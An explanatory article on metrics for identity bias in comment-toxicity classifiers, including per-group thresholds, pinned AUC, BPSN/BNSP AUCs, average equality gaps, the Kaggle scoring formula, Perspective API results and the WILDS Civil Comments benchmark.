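The researcher also has to decide which step of the rule to measure. The FPR on first drafts measures how often harmless comments trigger a warning. The FPR on revised comments measures how often harmless comments are still held for a moderator, and it could be low simply because people learned to leave out the word "gay". Civil Comments can help only with the first, since it has no revised drafts scored under such a rule.

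Measuring a classifier at a single threshold works poorly when many sites use it with different settings, or when it only sorts comments for moderators. In those cases, researchers use measures based on AUC, which compare the scores themselves. Hartmann and colleagues report both threshold-based and AUC-based measures in their audit of commercial services.

### Separate thresholds for each identity

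If one threshold produces unequal error rates, a site could in principle use a different one for each group. Hardt and colleagues show how to choose these thresholds so that a classifier satisfies equalised odds without being retrained. In the example, thresholds of 0.60 for the background and 0.80 for the subgroup give both groups an FPR of 0% and an FNR of 25%.

Equalising the rates makes the classifier less accurate on the background. With a threshold of 0.5, it makes no mistakes there. No threshold avoids mistakes on the subgroup, because one of its harmless comments scored 0.75 and one of its toxic comments only 0.65. To equalise the rates, the site has to raise the background threshold until it misses a toxic comment that it would otherwise have caught. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that equalised odds forces a classifier to perform as poorly on every group as it does on the hardest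 one.

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" uses 301,536 American credit scores to estimate how much profit a hypothetical lender would lose under different fairness criteria. Using one threshold for all races would have earned the lender 99.3% of the maximum profit. Equal opportunity reduced this to 92.8%, equalised odds to 80.2% and demographic parity to 69.8%. These percentages don't apply to comment moderation, but there too, equalising both error rates will generally reduce performance more than equalising one.

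In many cases no pair of fixed thresholds equalises both rates. Hardt and colleagues therefore give a group two thresholds and decide at random about the scores in between. A news site would then publish one comment and block another with the same score, which would be difficult to explain to readers. Equalising only the FPR usually avoids this randomisation.

The greatest practical obstacle to using a different threshold for each group is that the site must know which groups a new comment mentions. Raters supplied this information for the test data, but nobody supplies it for new comments. Beutel and colleagues point out that methods that adjust decisions by group fail when the group is unknown at the time of the decision. A site could train a second classifier to detect identity mentions, but it would make its own mistakes, particularly with indirect references such as "same-sex marriage".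 The site would also need a rule for comments that mention several groups with different thresholds. For rare groups, it would have to set the threshold from very few examples, so chance would have a large influence on the threshold.

*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that unequal FPRs are not in themselves unfair, and that equalising them can hurt the people it is meant to help. It describes a case in which equal rates would require a stricter standard for giving Black defendants a benefit, so fewer would receive it. A similar problem arises in moderation. In the example, raising the subgroup's threshold from 0.5 to 0.80 stops two harmless comments from being flagged, but also lets through a toxic one, which may be an attack on the group. People who abuse Muslims would face a more lenient rule than people who insult someone without mentioning a group.

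Separate thresholds also do not reliably narrow the gaps in practice. When Surana tried them on Civil Comments, the error gap hardly changed for comments about white people and grew for comments about Muslims.

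## How can scores be compared without choosing a threshold?

If a classifier gives a harmless comment 0.30 and a toxic one 0.55, it has ordered them correctly, and any threshold between those scores will separate them. AUC is the share of correctly ordered pairs when every toxic comment in the test set is paired with every non-toxic one. A tie counts as half. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

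The sixteen-comment example has eight toxic and eight non-toxic comments, which makes 64 pairs. The classifier orders 60 of them correctly, so its AUC is 60/64, or about 0.94.

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of toxic comments flagged against the false positive rate (FPR) as the threshold moves from 1 to 0, and the area under it equals the share of correctly ordered pairs.

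AUC doesn't depend on how common toxicity is. If the test set contained ten copies of each toxic comment, 600 of the 640 pairs would be in the right order, the same fraction as before. This is a considerable advantage with Civil Comments, where the share of comments that are toxic varies widely between groups.

Calculating the AUC requires the original scores. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 first, with 0.5 as the cutoff, creates ties and gives an AUC of 0.875 for the same sixteen comments. A different cutoff would give a different AUC, so the result would again depend on the choice of threshold.

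### Why one AUC for the whole test set hides the problem

In all four misordered pairs, the non-toxic comment mentions the identity. The overall AUC does not show this. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a study of biased labels in medical data, shows how to split an overall AUC into a weighted average of four AUCs: one for the pairs within each of two groups, and two for the pairs that combine a positive case from one group with a negative case from the other. For the sixteen comments, the four values are 16/16, 15/16, 13/16 and 16/16. They have equal weight because there are four comments of each kind.

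The weights are very unequal in real data. Suppose comments mentioning some identity make up 2% of the non-toxic comments in a test set and 7% of the toxic ones. Pairs of a toxic background comment and a non-toxic subgroup comment are then 93% × 2%, or 1.9%, of all pairs. If a classifier ordered these pairs no better than chance, it would severely over-flag non-toxic comments that mention the identity, but its overall AUC would be less than 0.01 lower than if it ordered them perfectly.

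Calculating AUC within each group doesn't solve the problem either. Dixon and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated scores for comments containing the words "tall", "average" and "short". The scores were much higher for comments with "short", whether or not they were toxic. The AUC was still 0.93 for each word, because toxic comments tended to score higher than harmless comments containing the same word. The AUC for all the comments together was only 0.79, but that figure doesn't show which word lowered it.

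### Pinned AUC

Dixon and colleagues' solution in 2018 was pinned AUC. The researcher takes a sample of comments from the subgroup and an equally large sample from the full test set, combines them, and calculates the AUC of the mixture:

Pinned AUC of group t = AUC(sample of Dₜ + sample of D)

Here Dₜ is the subgroup and D is the full test set. In the simulation, pinned AUC was 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two words, so it correctly singled out "short".

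The team also proposed summing the absolute differences between each group's pinned AUC and the overall AUC. This sum fails on their own example, where the overall AUC is 0.79, because "short" adds nothing to it, while "tall" and "average" add 0.05 each.

The researchers found a more serious flaw when they moved from template sentences to real comments. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) reports that pinned AUC can obscure bias unless the share of toxic comments in each group is carefully controlled. AUC itself doesn't depend on how common toxicity is, but pinned AUC combines comments from two sources. If a subgroup's comments are toxic unusually often, they make up more of the toxic comments in the mixture and fewer of the harmless ones, which changes the weights of the four smaller AUCs.

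The scores from the sixteen-comment example can show the size of the effect. Suppose a large test set has the same distribution of scores, 8% of its comments are toxic, and the subgroup is so small that a sample of the full set is almost entirely background comments. The last two columns differ only in the share of subgroup comments that are toxic.

| Pairs in the mixture | AUC | Weight if 8% of the subgroup is toxic | Weight if 28% is toxic |
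|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic subgroup, non-toxic subgroup | 0.94 | 25% | 34% |
| Toxic background, non-toxic background | 1.00 | 25% | 12% |
| Toxic background, non-toxic subgroup | 0.81 | 25% | 10% |
| Toxic subgroup, non-toxic background | 1.00 | 25% | 44% |
| **Pinned AUC** | | **0.938** | **0.960** |

Pinned AUC rises although the classifier scores harmless and toxic comments exactly as before. The pairs that reveal over-flagging have simply become rarer.

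In Civil Comments, 28% of comments that mention homosexuality are toxic. Pinned AUC would therefore be misleadingly high for one of the groups that classifiers are most likely to over-flag. Dixon and colleagues' template sentences avoided this problem because half of the sentences for each identity term were toxic. In *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias*, Vaidya, Mai and Ning (2019) tested classifiers on Civil Comments and left out pinned AUC because the toxic share differs between groups in the dataset.

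### Three AUCs for each group

Borkan and colleagues replaced pinned AUC with three measures, each of which uses a different kind of pair. BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", and BNSP for "background negative, subgroup positive", where "positive" means toxic and "negative" means non-toxic.

| Measure | Scores of the toxic comments | Scores of the non-toxic comments | Correct pairs |
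|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Subgroup: 0.65, 0.85, 0.92, 0.95 | Subgroup: 0.25, 0.40, 0.60, 0.75 | 15 of 16 (0.94) |
| BPSN AUC | Background: 0.55, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | Subgroup: 0.25, 0.40, 0.60, 0.75 | 13 of 16 (0.81) |
| BNSP AUC | Subgroup: 0.65, 0.85, 0.92, 0.95 | Background: 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 16 of 16 (1.00) |

A low BPSN AUC means harmless comments about the group often score higher than toxic comments that don't mention it, so the classifier will flag too many harmless comments about the group at many thresholds. A low BNSP AUC means toxic comments about the group often score lower than harmless comments that don't mention it, so the classifier will tend to miss them. A low subgroup AUC means the classifier has trouble telling toxic from harmless comments within the group.

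In the example, the classifier separates toxic from harmless comments well within the subgroup, and no toxic subgroup comment scores below a harmless background comment. But it scores harmless subgroup comments too high relative to toxic background comments. The subgroup AUC and the overall AUC happen to be both 0.9375, so a researcher who compared only those two figures would miss this problem.

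BPSN AUC can also be low for a reason unrelated to the group. If a classifier gives low scores to many toxic background comments, perhaps because they are sarcastic, many harmless comments will outscore them, whether or not they mention the group. Computing AUC on the background alone helps check for this, because it uses the same toxic comments. In the example, the background AUC is 16/16, so the drop to 13/16 must come from the harmless subgroup comments.

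Researchers calculate the three measures separately for each identity, and a comment can belong to more than one subgroup. notebook.community's *Conversations Toxicity Detection*, which reproduces the Kaggle competition's description of the data, includes a comment whose writer says "i'm a white woman in my late 60's". This comment belongs to the subgroups for women and for white people, and to the background for Muslims. The background for each identity therefore includes comments about other groups. If a classifier gives inflated scores to several groups, some toxic comments in the background have inflated scores too. Each group's BPSN AUC is then slightly better than it would be against comments that mention no group.

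These measures can be imprecise for small groups even when there are many pairs. The 260 or so test comments that mention transgender people form more than 11,000 pairs, but each toxic comment appears in about 204 of them. By a standard approximation, a subgroup AUC of 0.85 from these comments has a margin of error of about 0.07.

*A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (2022) applies the same three measures to Twitter's models for detecting abuse, with each subgroup made up of the tweets that contain a particular keyword. It estimates the margin of error by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new test sets at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the measure on each one to see how much the result varies.

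### The average equality gap

Scores can differ between groups without putting any toxic comment below a harmless one. Borkan and colleagues therefore added two measures that compare comments with the same label. The average equality gap (AEG) extends the equality gap, which applies at one threshold, to the whole range of scores:

Positive AEG = ½ − P(a toxic background comment scores higher than a toxic subgroup comment)

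Negative AEG = ½ − P(a non-toxic background comment scores higher than a non-toxic subgroup comment)

AUC is best when toxic comments always outscore non-toxic ones, but the AEG is best at 0, when neither group outscores the other more than half the time. An AEG of 0.5 means that the subgroup comment always scores higher, and −0.5 means that it always scores lower.

The background comment scores higher in four of the example's sixteen pairs of toxic comments, because 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 all exceed 0.65, and 0.90 also exceeds 0.85. The positive AEG is therefore ½ − 4/16, or 0.25. The background comment scores higher in only one pair of non-toxic comments (0.30 against 0.25), so the negative AEG is ½ − 1/16, or 0.4375. Both values are above zero, so the classifier gives higher scores to comments about the group whether or not they are toxic, and the shift is greater for the non-toxic ones.

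The pair formula above is the right one for calculating the positive AEG. Borkan and colleagues also define this AEG as an area between two curves and treat the definitions as equivalent, but the area formula as printed gives the opposite sign. Their reported results follow the pair formula, in which a positive value means that the subgroup's scores are higher.

The AEG depends only on which comment scores higher, not on how much higher. If every harmless background comment scored 0.10 and every harmless subgroup comment scored 0.11, the negative AEG would reach its maximum of 0.5, but only a site with a threshold between those two scores would treat the groups differently. Borkan and colleagues therefore consider a high AEG a possible sign of harmful bias, and differences in the AUCs between groups a likely one.

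### Seven simulated classifiers

Borkan and colleagues simulated seven sets of scores to show which measure responds to which kind of bias. In each set, the background is well behaved and the subgroup differs from it in a known way.

| Subgroup scores compared with the background | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Positive AEG | Negative AEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Slightly higher | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
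| B. Much higher | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C. Much higher, and most comments toxic | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D. Much lower | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| E. Toxic and non-toxic closer together | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| F. More spread out, no overlap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| G. More spread out, with overlap | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

Only the AEGs change clearly with the small shift in A. A well-chosen threshold would still separate toxic from harmless comments almost perfectly in both groups, so this bias might never affect anyone. In B, many harmless subgroup comments score higher than some toxic background comments, which lowers BPSN AUC to 0.76. A threshold that suits the background would flag too many harmless subgroup comments.

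C has the same shift as B, but toxic comments far outnumber harmless ones in the subgroup. All five values are the same as in B, but pinned AUC would have changed. D reverses the shift in B. The subgroup's scores are too low, so BNSP AUC falls and the classifier would miss abuse of the group.

The subgroup AUCs for E and G are almost identical, but the AEGs show different causes. In E, the classifier scores toxic comments about the group too low and harmless ones too high, so the two AEGs have opposite signs. In G, its scores for the group are erratically too high or too low, and the AEGs are near zero.

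The AEGs also reach their limit of 0.5 in B. If the subgroup's scores rose further, both AEGs would stay the same, and only the AUCs could show that the bias had worsened.

None of the five measures responds to F. Suppose scores are spread evenly within these ranges: 0.20 to 0.30 for harmless background comments, 0.70 to 0.80 for toxic background comments, 0.05 to 0.45 for harmless subgroup comments, and 0.55 to 0.95 for toxic subgroup comments. Every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one, so every AUC is 1. A subgroup comment is as likely to score above a background comment with the same label as below it, so both AEGs are 0. But a site with a threshold of 0.35 would flag a quarter of the harmless subgroup comments and none of the harmless background comments. Plotting each group's FPR at every threshold would show this difference.

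Two groups can have an AEG of 0 and different average scores, although Borkan and colleagues say that an AEG of 0 means the averages are identical. Suppose all toxic background comments score 0.80, while half of the toxic subgroup comments score 0.81 and the other half 0.30. The positive AEG is 0, but the subgroup's average is only about 0.56. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would catch all the toxic background comments but miss half of the toxic subgroup comments. An AEG near zero therefore doesn't rule out a large gap between the groups at the threshold a site uses.

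### The Kaggle competition's score

With three AUCs for each of nine identities, plus the overall AUC, a classifier has 28 results. Jigsaw's 2019 competition on Kaggle needed a single number to rank its entrants, who according to Jigsaw made up more than 3,000 teams. It used this formula:

Score = ¼ × overall AUC + ¼ × M(subgroup AUCs) + ¼ × M(BPSN AUCs) + ¼ × M(BNSP AUCs)

M is a power mean, which combines the values m₁ to m_N for the N identities:

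M = ((m₁ᵖ + m₂ᵖ + … + m_Nᵖ) / N)^(1/p), with p = −5

The nine identities were male, female, homosexual (gay or lesbian), Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Black, white, and psychiatric disability or mental illness. The score did not include the AEGs.

If p were 1, M would be the ordinary average. A negative exponent gives more influence to low values because raising a smaller number to a negative power produces a larger result. For example, 0.95 to the power of −5 is 1.29, but 0.70 to the power of −5 is 5.95. If a classifier has a BPSN AUC of 0.95 for eight identities and 0.70 for the ninth, the ordinary average is 0.92 and the power mean is 0.89.

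The exponent also affects how much each improvement raises the power mean. Raising the ninth identity from 0.70 to 0.75 would increase the power mean by 0.020, whereas raising one of the others from 0.95 to 1 would increase it by only 0.003. Both changes would raise an ordinary average by the same amount.

But the penalty for neglecting one group is still small. The power mean of 0.89 is much closer to the average than to the worst value, and it counts for only a quarter of the score. If a classifier's BPSN AUC for one identity fell from 0.95 to 0.70 and nothing else changed, its competition score would drop by about 0.015. An entrant could offset this by improving results unrelated to over-flagging.

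*MAFIA* (2024), for example, presents a method for reducing bias in language models by adding small trained modules. It introduces its test on the competition data with the problem of classifiers rating "I am a gay man" as toxic. The method raised BERT's competition score from 0.88 to 0.89. The average BNSP AUC rose from 0.92 to 0.95, which means the classifier became better at ranking toxic comments about the groups above harmless background comments. But the average BPSN AUC stayed at 0.86, so there was no visible improvement on the error that makes "I am a gay man" look toxic.

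Papers also differ in what they call the generalised mean. Vaidya and colleagues took the exponent of −5 from the competition but applied the power mean only to the nine subgroup AUCs. On that measure, a network they trained to predict toxicity and identity mentions together scored 0.941, against 0.932 for the best alternative. They attribute this mainly to fewer false positives, but subgroup AUC alone can't show that, because it stays the same if all of a group's scores shift upward. Their BPSN AUC results are better evidence, with average improvements of roughly 5–7% for comments that mention gay, Black, Muslim or Jewish people. They also consider BPSN AUC the stronger measure for studying over-flagging.

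A safer practice is to publish a separate power mean for each of the three AUCs. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) does this for language models compressed by storing their weights less precisely. Readers can then see whether compression led to over-flagging or to missed abuse, though not which group it affected. The study of Twitter's models summarises differences between groups directly, using the gap between the best and worst groups and a standard deviation adjusted for sampling error. A classifier that performs equally badly for every group would do well on both measures, so they are useful only alongside the AUCs.

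### A shared threshold

Koh and colleagues, who built the WILDS version of Civil Comments, object that subgroup AUC is computed as if a site could set a separate threshold for each group. The objection is sound, because subgroup AUC doesn't measure how badly a shared threshold would work. In simulation B, the subgroup AUC is a perfect 1.0 because some threshold separates toxic from harmless comments about the group, but that threshold is too high for the background comments.

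The objection doesn't apply to BPSN and BNSP AUC, which compare comments across groups. Each falls when no shared threshold separates toxic comments in one group from harmless comments in the other, as BPSN AUC does in B. If the BPSN, BNSP, subgroup and background AUCs are all 1, at least one threshold perfectly separates toxic from harmless comments in both groups.

When the values are below 1, though, a site can't use them to predict what will happen at its own threshold. BPSN AUC equals 1 minus the subgroup's average FPR over thresholds placed at the scores of the toxic background comments. In the sixteen-comment example, those scores are 0.55, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, where the subgroup's FPR is 50%, 25%, 0% and 0%. The average is 18.75%, so the BPSN AUC is 0.8125. But a site with a threshold of 0.55 would flag half of the harmless comments about the group, and one with a threshold of 0.80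 would flag none.

Because BPSN AUC averages over thresholds, it can also rank two classifiers in the wrong order for a particular site. A classifier that over-flags a group only at low thresholds may have a worse BPSN AUC than one that over-flags it moderately at 0.8, but the first would be better for a site that flags comments scoring above 0.8.

All five measures are also unaffected by the scale of the scores, so they don't measure calibration. If a developer halved every score in the example, each measure would keep the same value, but a site with a threshold of 0.5 would no longer flag anything. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that such measures describe the scores and don't guarantee similar results at every threshold. They leave finding thresholds that minimise bias to later work.

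## What did these measures find in Google's Perspective classifier?

Perspective did well on Jigsaw's ordinary test data. Users discovered that it gave high scores to harmless comments with identity terms, according to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*. In 2019 Borkan and colleagues applied their five measures to two versions of the classifier, the original (TOXICITY@1) and the latest at the time (TOXICITY@6). Jigsaw had trained TOXICITY@6 with extra harmless text containing identity terms, the remedy that Dixon and colleagues had tried on Wikipedia comments. Perspective later changed without announcement, so the results apply only to these two versions.

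### The test on template sentences

The first test used the 77,000 artificial sentences of Dixon and colleagues, which insert 50 identity terms into the same templates. Half of the sentences are toxic, and there are an average of 1,540 per term. The background for each term is the set of sentences with the other 49 terms.

Borkan and colleagues list the 20 terms with the worst results. Nine of them show the range:

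| Term | BPSN AUC, TOXICITY@1 | BPSN AUC, TOXICITY@6 | Negative AEG, TOXICITY@1 | Negative AEG, TOXICITY@6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| heterosexual | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| queer | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
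| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| female | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.02 | −0.13 |

A BPSN AUC of 0.43 is worse than chance. It means a harmless sentence such as "homosexual people are just like everyone else" scored higher than a toxic sentence about some other group in 57% of pairs. With TOXICITY@6, that happened in 9% of pairs. For "gay", the share of misordered pairs fell from 43% to 16%, but that left "gay" with the lowest BPSN AUC of any term.

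TOXICITY@1 had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 for both "gay" and "homosexual", so toxic sentences with either word almost always scored higher than harmless sentences with the same word. However, the scores for both toxic and harmless sentences with these words were too high.

Both versions seem to have missed little abuse on the templates. With TOXICITY@1, most of the listed terms had a BNSP AUC of 0.97 or 0.98, and the small shortfall from a perfect score of 1 probably comes from over-flagging harmless sentences that contain other terms. The BNSP AUC for "african american", for example, compares toxic sentences about African Americans with harmless sentences about everyone else. The 49 other terms include "homosexual", "gay" and "lesbian", whose harmless sentences scored higher than toxic ones in 57%, 43% and 33% of pairs. Averaged over the 49 terms, those errors alone would lower a typical BNSP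 AUC to about 0.97. The same calculation for TOXICITY@6 gives 0.99, which is also close to the published values.

### Why one measure for "gay" improved and the other did not

The negative AEG for "gay" fell from 0.48 to 0.47, while its BPSN AUC rose by 0.27. Both measures use the same harmless sentences about gay people, but BPSN AUC compares them with toxic sentences about other groups, and the negative AEG compares them with harmless ones.

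Suppose harmless sentences about other groups all score below 0.20, and toxic ones are spread evenly between 0.50 and 1. If retraining lowers every harmless sentence with "gay" from 0.72 to 0.58, the BPSN AUC rises from 0.56 to 0.84, because more of the toxic sentences now score above them. The negative AEG stays at its maximum of 0.5, because they all still score above every harmless sentence about another group. A site with a threshold of 0.65 would no longer flag them, but a site with a threshold of 0.55 would still flag them all.

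Perspective scored harmless sentences containing "gay" higher than harmless sentences without the word in 98% of comparisons before retraining and 97% afterwards. The retrained classifier evidently still reacted to the word, but less strongly.

Borkan and colleagues say the upward shift of harmless sentences was reduced but not eliminated. That fits "homosexual" and "transgender", but the negative AEG got worse for "bisexual", "queer" and "black". The way the measure is calculated may explain part of this worsening. Each term's sentences serve as background for all the others, so if every term has the same number of harmless sentences, the 50 negative AEGs must add up to zero. When harmless sentences with "female" or "nonbinary" move down the ranking, others move up, even if their own scores stay the same. For "black", the change did not affect the order of toxic and harmless sentences, since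 the BPSN AUC reached 1.00. For "queer", the BPSN AUC and the subgroup AUC each fell by 0.01, so the classifier may have become slightly worse at handling the word.

### The test on Civil Comments

Borkan and colleagues then ran both versions on Civil Comments, using the raters' identity labels instead of a word list to define the subgroups. They reported results for identities with more than 100 comments under 100 characters long, which let them examine short comments separately.

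The AUCs were lower than on the templates and varied more between groups. Subgroup and BPSN AUCs tended to be lower than BNSP AUCs, so the main problem was again high scores for harmless comments about a group. This problem was worst for comments mentioning Black, gay or Jewish people and mildest for those mentioning men, Christians or Asian people. Borkan and colleagues observe that commenters often attack the first three groups, and that the pattern matches common stereotypes.

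On the templates, TOXICITY@6 scored a toxic sentence with "gay" higher than a toxic sentence about another group 85% of the time. But on Civil Comments the positive AEG was usually below zero, which means that toxic comments about a group tended to score lower than other toxic comments. Harmless comments about the group scored too high and toxic ones too low, as in simulation E, where the classifier has trouble telling the two apart.

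A likely reason is that every toxic template contains a blunt insult, such as "I hate all" or "gross and universally terrible", and an identity term raises its score further. In real comments, hostility towards a group is often a stereotype or an argument without a rude word, which is harder to detect than the plain name-calling that makes up much of the toxicity in the background. If so, lowering the scores of all comments about a group would reduce over-flagging but make the classifier miss more abuse.

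### Why mainly short comments improved

TOXICITY@6 did better than TOXICITY@1 on short comments for most identities and most measures. The improvement was much smaller across comments of all lengths. Since the full set includes the short comments, results on longer comments must have improved very little.

Much of this is due to the training data. Dixon and colleagues retrained the classifier with many more short, harmless examples containing words like "gay" but few additional long ones, because the imbalance for these words was greatest among short comments.

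TOXICITY@1 was also more biased on short comments than overall. Its scores for toxic and harmless short comments that mention gay people overlapped almost entirely, and both overlapped with its scores for toxic comments in the background. TOXICITY@6 scored the harmless comments lower, though still not low enough. Borkan and colleagues conclude that the retraining brought the bias in short comments into line with the overall bias.

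Results did not improve for some identities, including Black and Asian people. Jigsaw had added no harmless text for those two groups, which supports this explanation. The word "black" had been only slightly more common in toxic Wikipedia comments than in all Wikipedia comments, so there was hardly any imbalance to correct. But comments about Black people were still among the most over-flagged in Civil Comments. Counting words in the training data had identified the problem with "gay" but not the problem with comments about Black people.

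The results for short comments are less precise than the others. If a group had 100 short comments, 28 of them toxic, a subgroup AUC of 0.85 would have a margin of error of nearly 0.1. Both versions scored the same comments, so some of the chance variation cancels out when comparing them, but small differences between groups mean little. The improvement across most identities is more reliable than the result for any single identity.

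### Templates and real comments as test material

In *Conversation—AI*, a presentation for Jigsaw, Vasserman called the template results "real improvement" and the Civil Comments results "mixed". A developer who used only the templates would have concluded that the retraining had nearly solved the problem for most terms.

The templates were a favourable test for this remedy. Jigsaw chose which words to balance from a list of identity terms, and the templates use a similar list. The published examples are also all short, and the remedy worked best on comments under 100 characters. One of the longest examples, "I am a gay person and I hate your guts and think you suck", has 57 characters. The templates also lack indirect mentions of a group.

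The two tests agree that gay people are among the groups that fare worst, but they disagree about Black people, so Borkan and colleagues are only partly right that the tests agree on the worst groups. On the templates, "black" had a BPSN AUC of 0.99 even with TOXICITY@1, and no word for Jewish people appears among the 20 worst terms. A good result on templates is therefore weak evidence that a classifier handles real comments about a group well.

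An important advantage of templates is that they isolate the effect of a word. "I am a gay person, ask me anything" and "I am a european person, ask me anything" differ only in the identity term, so any difference in score must come from that term. Real comments about different groups usually also differ in subject, tone and length, any of which may cause a low AUC. The labels of template sentences are also beyond dispute.

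The evidence from Borkan and colleagues does not fully support one of their main findings, that real data reveal more unintended bias than synthetic data. The AUCs were lower on real comments, but they would have been lower even for an unbiased classifier, because real comments are harder to judge and their labels contain mistakes. The team assumed the labels were reliable, citing the large number of ratings, but some comments had only three or four raters. The differences in AUC between groups are better evidence of bias than the lower values, although they could also partly reflect how hard each group's comments are to judge.

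Templates can show that a classifier reacts to the word "gay" and whether retraining has weakened the reaction, but estimating how often the classifier ranks comments about gay people wrongly in practice requires real comments. Borkan and colleagues did not determine how much the raters' identity labels add to a simple search for identity words. Running the measures on the comments selected by each method would show whether indirect mentions account for some of the difference between the template and real-comment results.

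### Evidence from outside Jigsaw

The five people who wrote the 2019 study all worked at Jigsaw, which designed the measures, assembled and labeled the comments, developed the remedy and built both versions of the classifier. They therefore had an interest in showing that the remedy had worked, and they also chose the length cutoff for short comments.

They did, however, publish results that reflect badly on their product, including how little it improved across comments of all lengths. They also released the dataset and the code, including the notebook *FATES Bias Analysis*, which calculates the measures for two Perspective models and separates out the comments under 100 characters. Other researchers could therefore check the calculations and apply the same test to their own classifiers.

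*An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021) later found the same pattern in several other models, using the negative AEG and the identity annotations in Civil Comments. Comments that mentioned an identity group scored higher than the comparison comments between 67.7% and 68.2% of the time, where an unbiased classifier would be at 50%. That corresponds to a negative AEG of about 0.18. This figure is an average over 13 groups, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.47 for "gay" on the templates.

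*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* reports that a model trained on labels from a control group of raters had lower BPSN AUCs for "gay", "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim" than for other terms. This is not independent confirmation, because Perspective API's list of its team's publications includes research on the same question, how a rater's identity affects toxicity labels.

Outsiders also tested Perspective. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports that the service rated people of colour and gay people as toxic. It also says that the *New York Times*, which used Perspective, had run a similar experiment and told its human moderators about the results. *An Evaluation of the Google Perspective API by Race and Gender* (Nakka, 2025), a study prompted by online abuse of American politicians, found significant racial and gender differences in the service's performance.

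## How does the WILDS benchmark standardise the comparison?

Jigsaw published its data and measures, but other researchers still had to decide which comments to hold back for testing, which identities to compare and which classifier to start from. Two teams testing different remedies for over-flagging could get different results just because they chose differently. WILDS, a collection of ten test datasets published in 2021, standardises these choices.

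All ten datasets concern distribution shift, where a program has to work on data that differ from its training data. In most of them, the new data come from a new source. For example, a program learns to spot tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals and is tested on slides from another. Civil Comments is the only dataset that deals purely with what Koh and colleagues call subpopulation shift. Its training and test comments come from the same news sites, but the main score measures only how well the classifier handles the kind of comment it handles worst.

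WILDS included a dataset only if standard training, which minimises the average error over all examples, did much worse on the shifted data. Civil Comments therefore had to show a large performance gap to be included, so the size of that gap is weak evidence about toxicity datasets in general.

Developers may use the identity labels during training, but at test time the classifier receives only the text, as it would on a news site. Koh and colleagues consider it relatively easy to predict from the text which identities a comment mentions.

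### The comments and the identities

The WILDS version contains only the 448,000 comments with identity annotations. It divides them by article, so no article has comments in more than one part.

| Part | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 269,038 | 60% |
| Validation | 45,180 | 10% |
| Test | 133,782 | 30% |

Comments under the same article often discuss the same people and repeat each other's phrases. A classifier trained on some of them would probably do better on the rest than on comments about new subjects.

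The Kaggle competition had also kept training and test articles apart. Koh and colleagues randomly moved some articles from the competition's training data into a new validation set and twice as many into the test set. The fixed validation set lets every team tune its classifier on the same comments, which makes methods easier to compare. The test set is about three times its original size, so results for small groups are more precise.

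WILDS also reduces the 24 identity options to eight: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white. "LGBTQ" combines the labels for homosexual, bisexual and transgender people with those for other sexual orientations and other genders. "Other religions" combines Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist and atheist with the original "other religion" label. WILDS made this reduction to get groups large enough to measure, and each of the eight has at least 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic test comments.

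The disadvantage is that merging groups can hide a problem with one of them. Borkan and colleagues found that comments about Jewish people were among those Perspective over-flagged most. WILDS pools these with comments about atheists, Hindus and Buddhists as "other religions", so a classifier could over-flag comments about Jewish people and still have a moderate error rate for the merged group.

WILDS drops a ninth identity that the Kaggle competition scored, psychiatric disability or mental illness, because there were too few comments for a reliable estimate. Koh and colleagues add that accuracy seemed higher for this identity than for the others, so including it would probably not have affected the worst-group result, but that observation comes from the same small sample. The eight remaining identities also leave out Asian, Latino and heterosexual people.

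### Sixteen cells and one headline figure

WILDS splits the comments that mention each of eight identities into toxic and non-toxic, which gives sixteen groups. It calculates the classifier's accuracy on each group and reports the lowest, called worst-group accuracy. Accuracy on non-toxic comments is 1 minus the false positive rate (FPR), and accuracy on toxic comments is 1 minus the false negative rate (FNR).

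The cells are split by label because a group's overall accuracy can hide different kinds of error. Suppose a test set has 800 harmless and 200 toxic comments about each of two groups. A classifier's only errors are wrongly flagging 100 harmless comments about the first group and missing 100 toxic comments about the second. It is 90% accurate for both groups. With separate cells, its accuracy is 87.5% on harmless comments about the first group and 50% on toxic comments about the second, so the worst-group accuracy is 50%.

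A program that flagged nothing would have a worst-group accuracy of zero, and so would a program that flagged everything. Worst-group accuracy also limits the error rates for every identity. If it is 95%, no identity has an FPR or FNR above 5%. At 70%, the FPR for some identity could be as high as 30%.

Accuracy is calculated from yes-or-no decisions, so it depends on the threshold used to make them. A classifier with one output for "toxic" and one for "non-toxic" normally predicts whichever label scores higher, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. WILDS therefore doesn't show how the same classifier would perform on a site that flags only comments scoring above 0.8.

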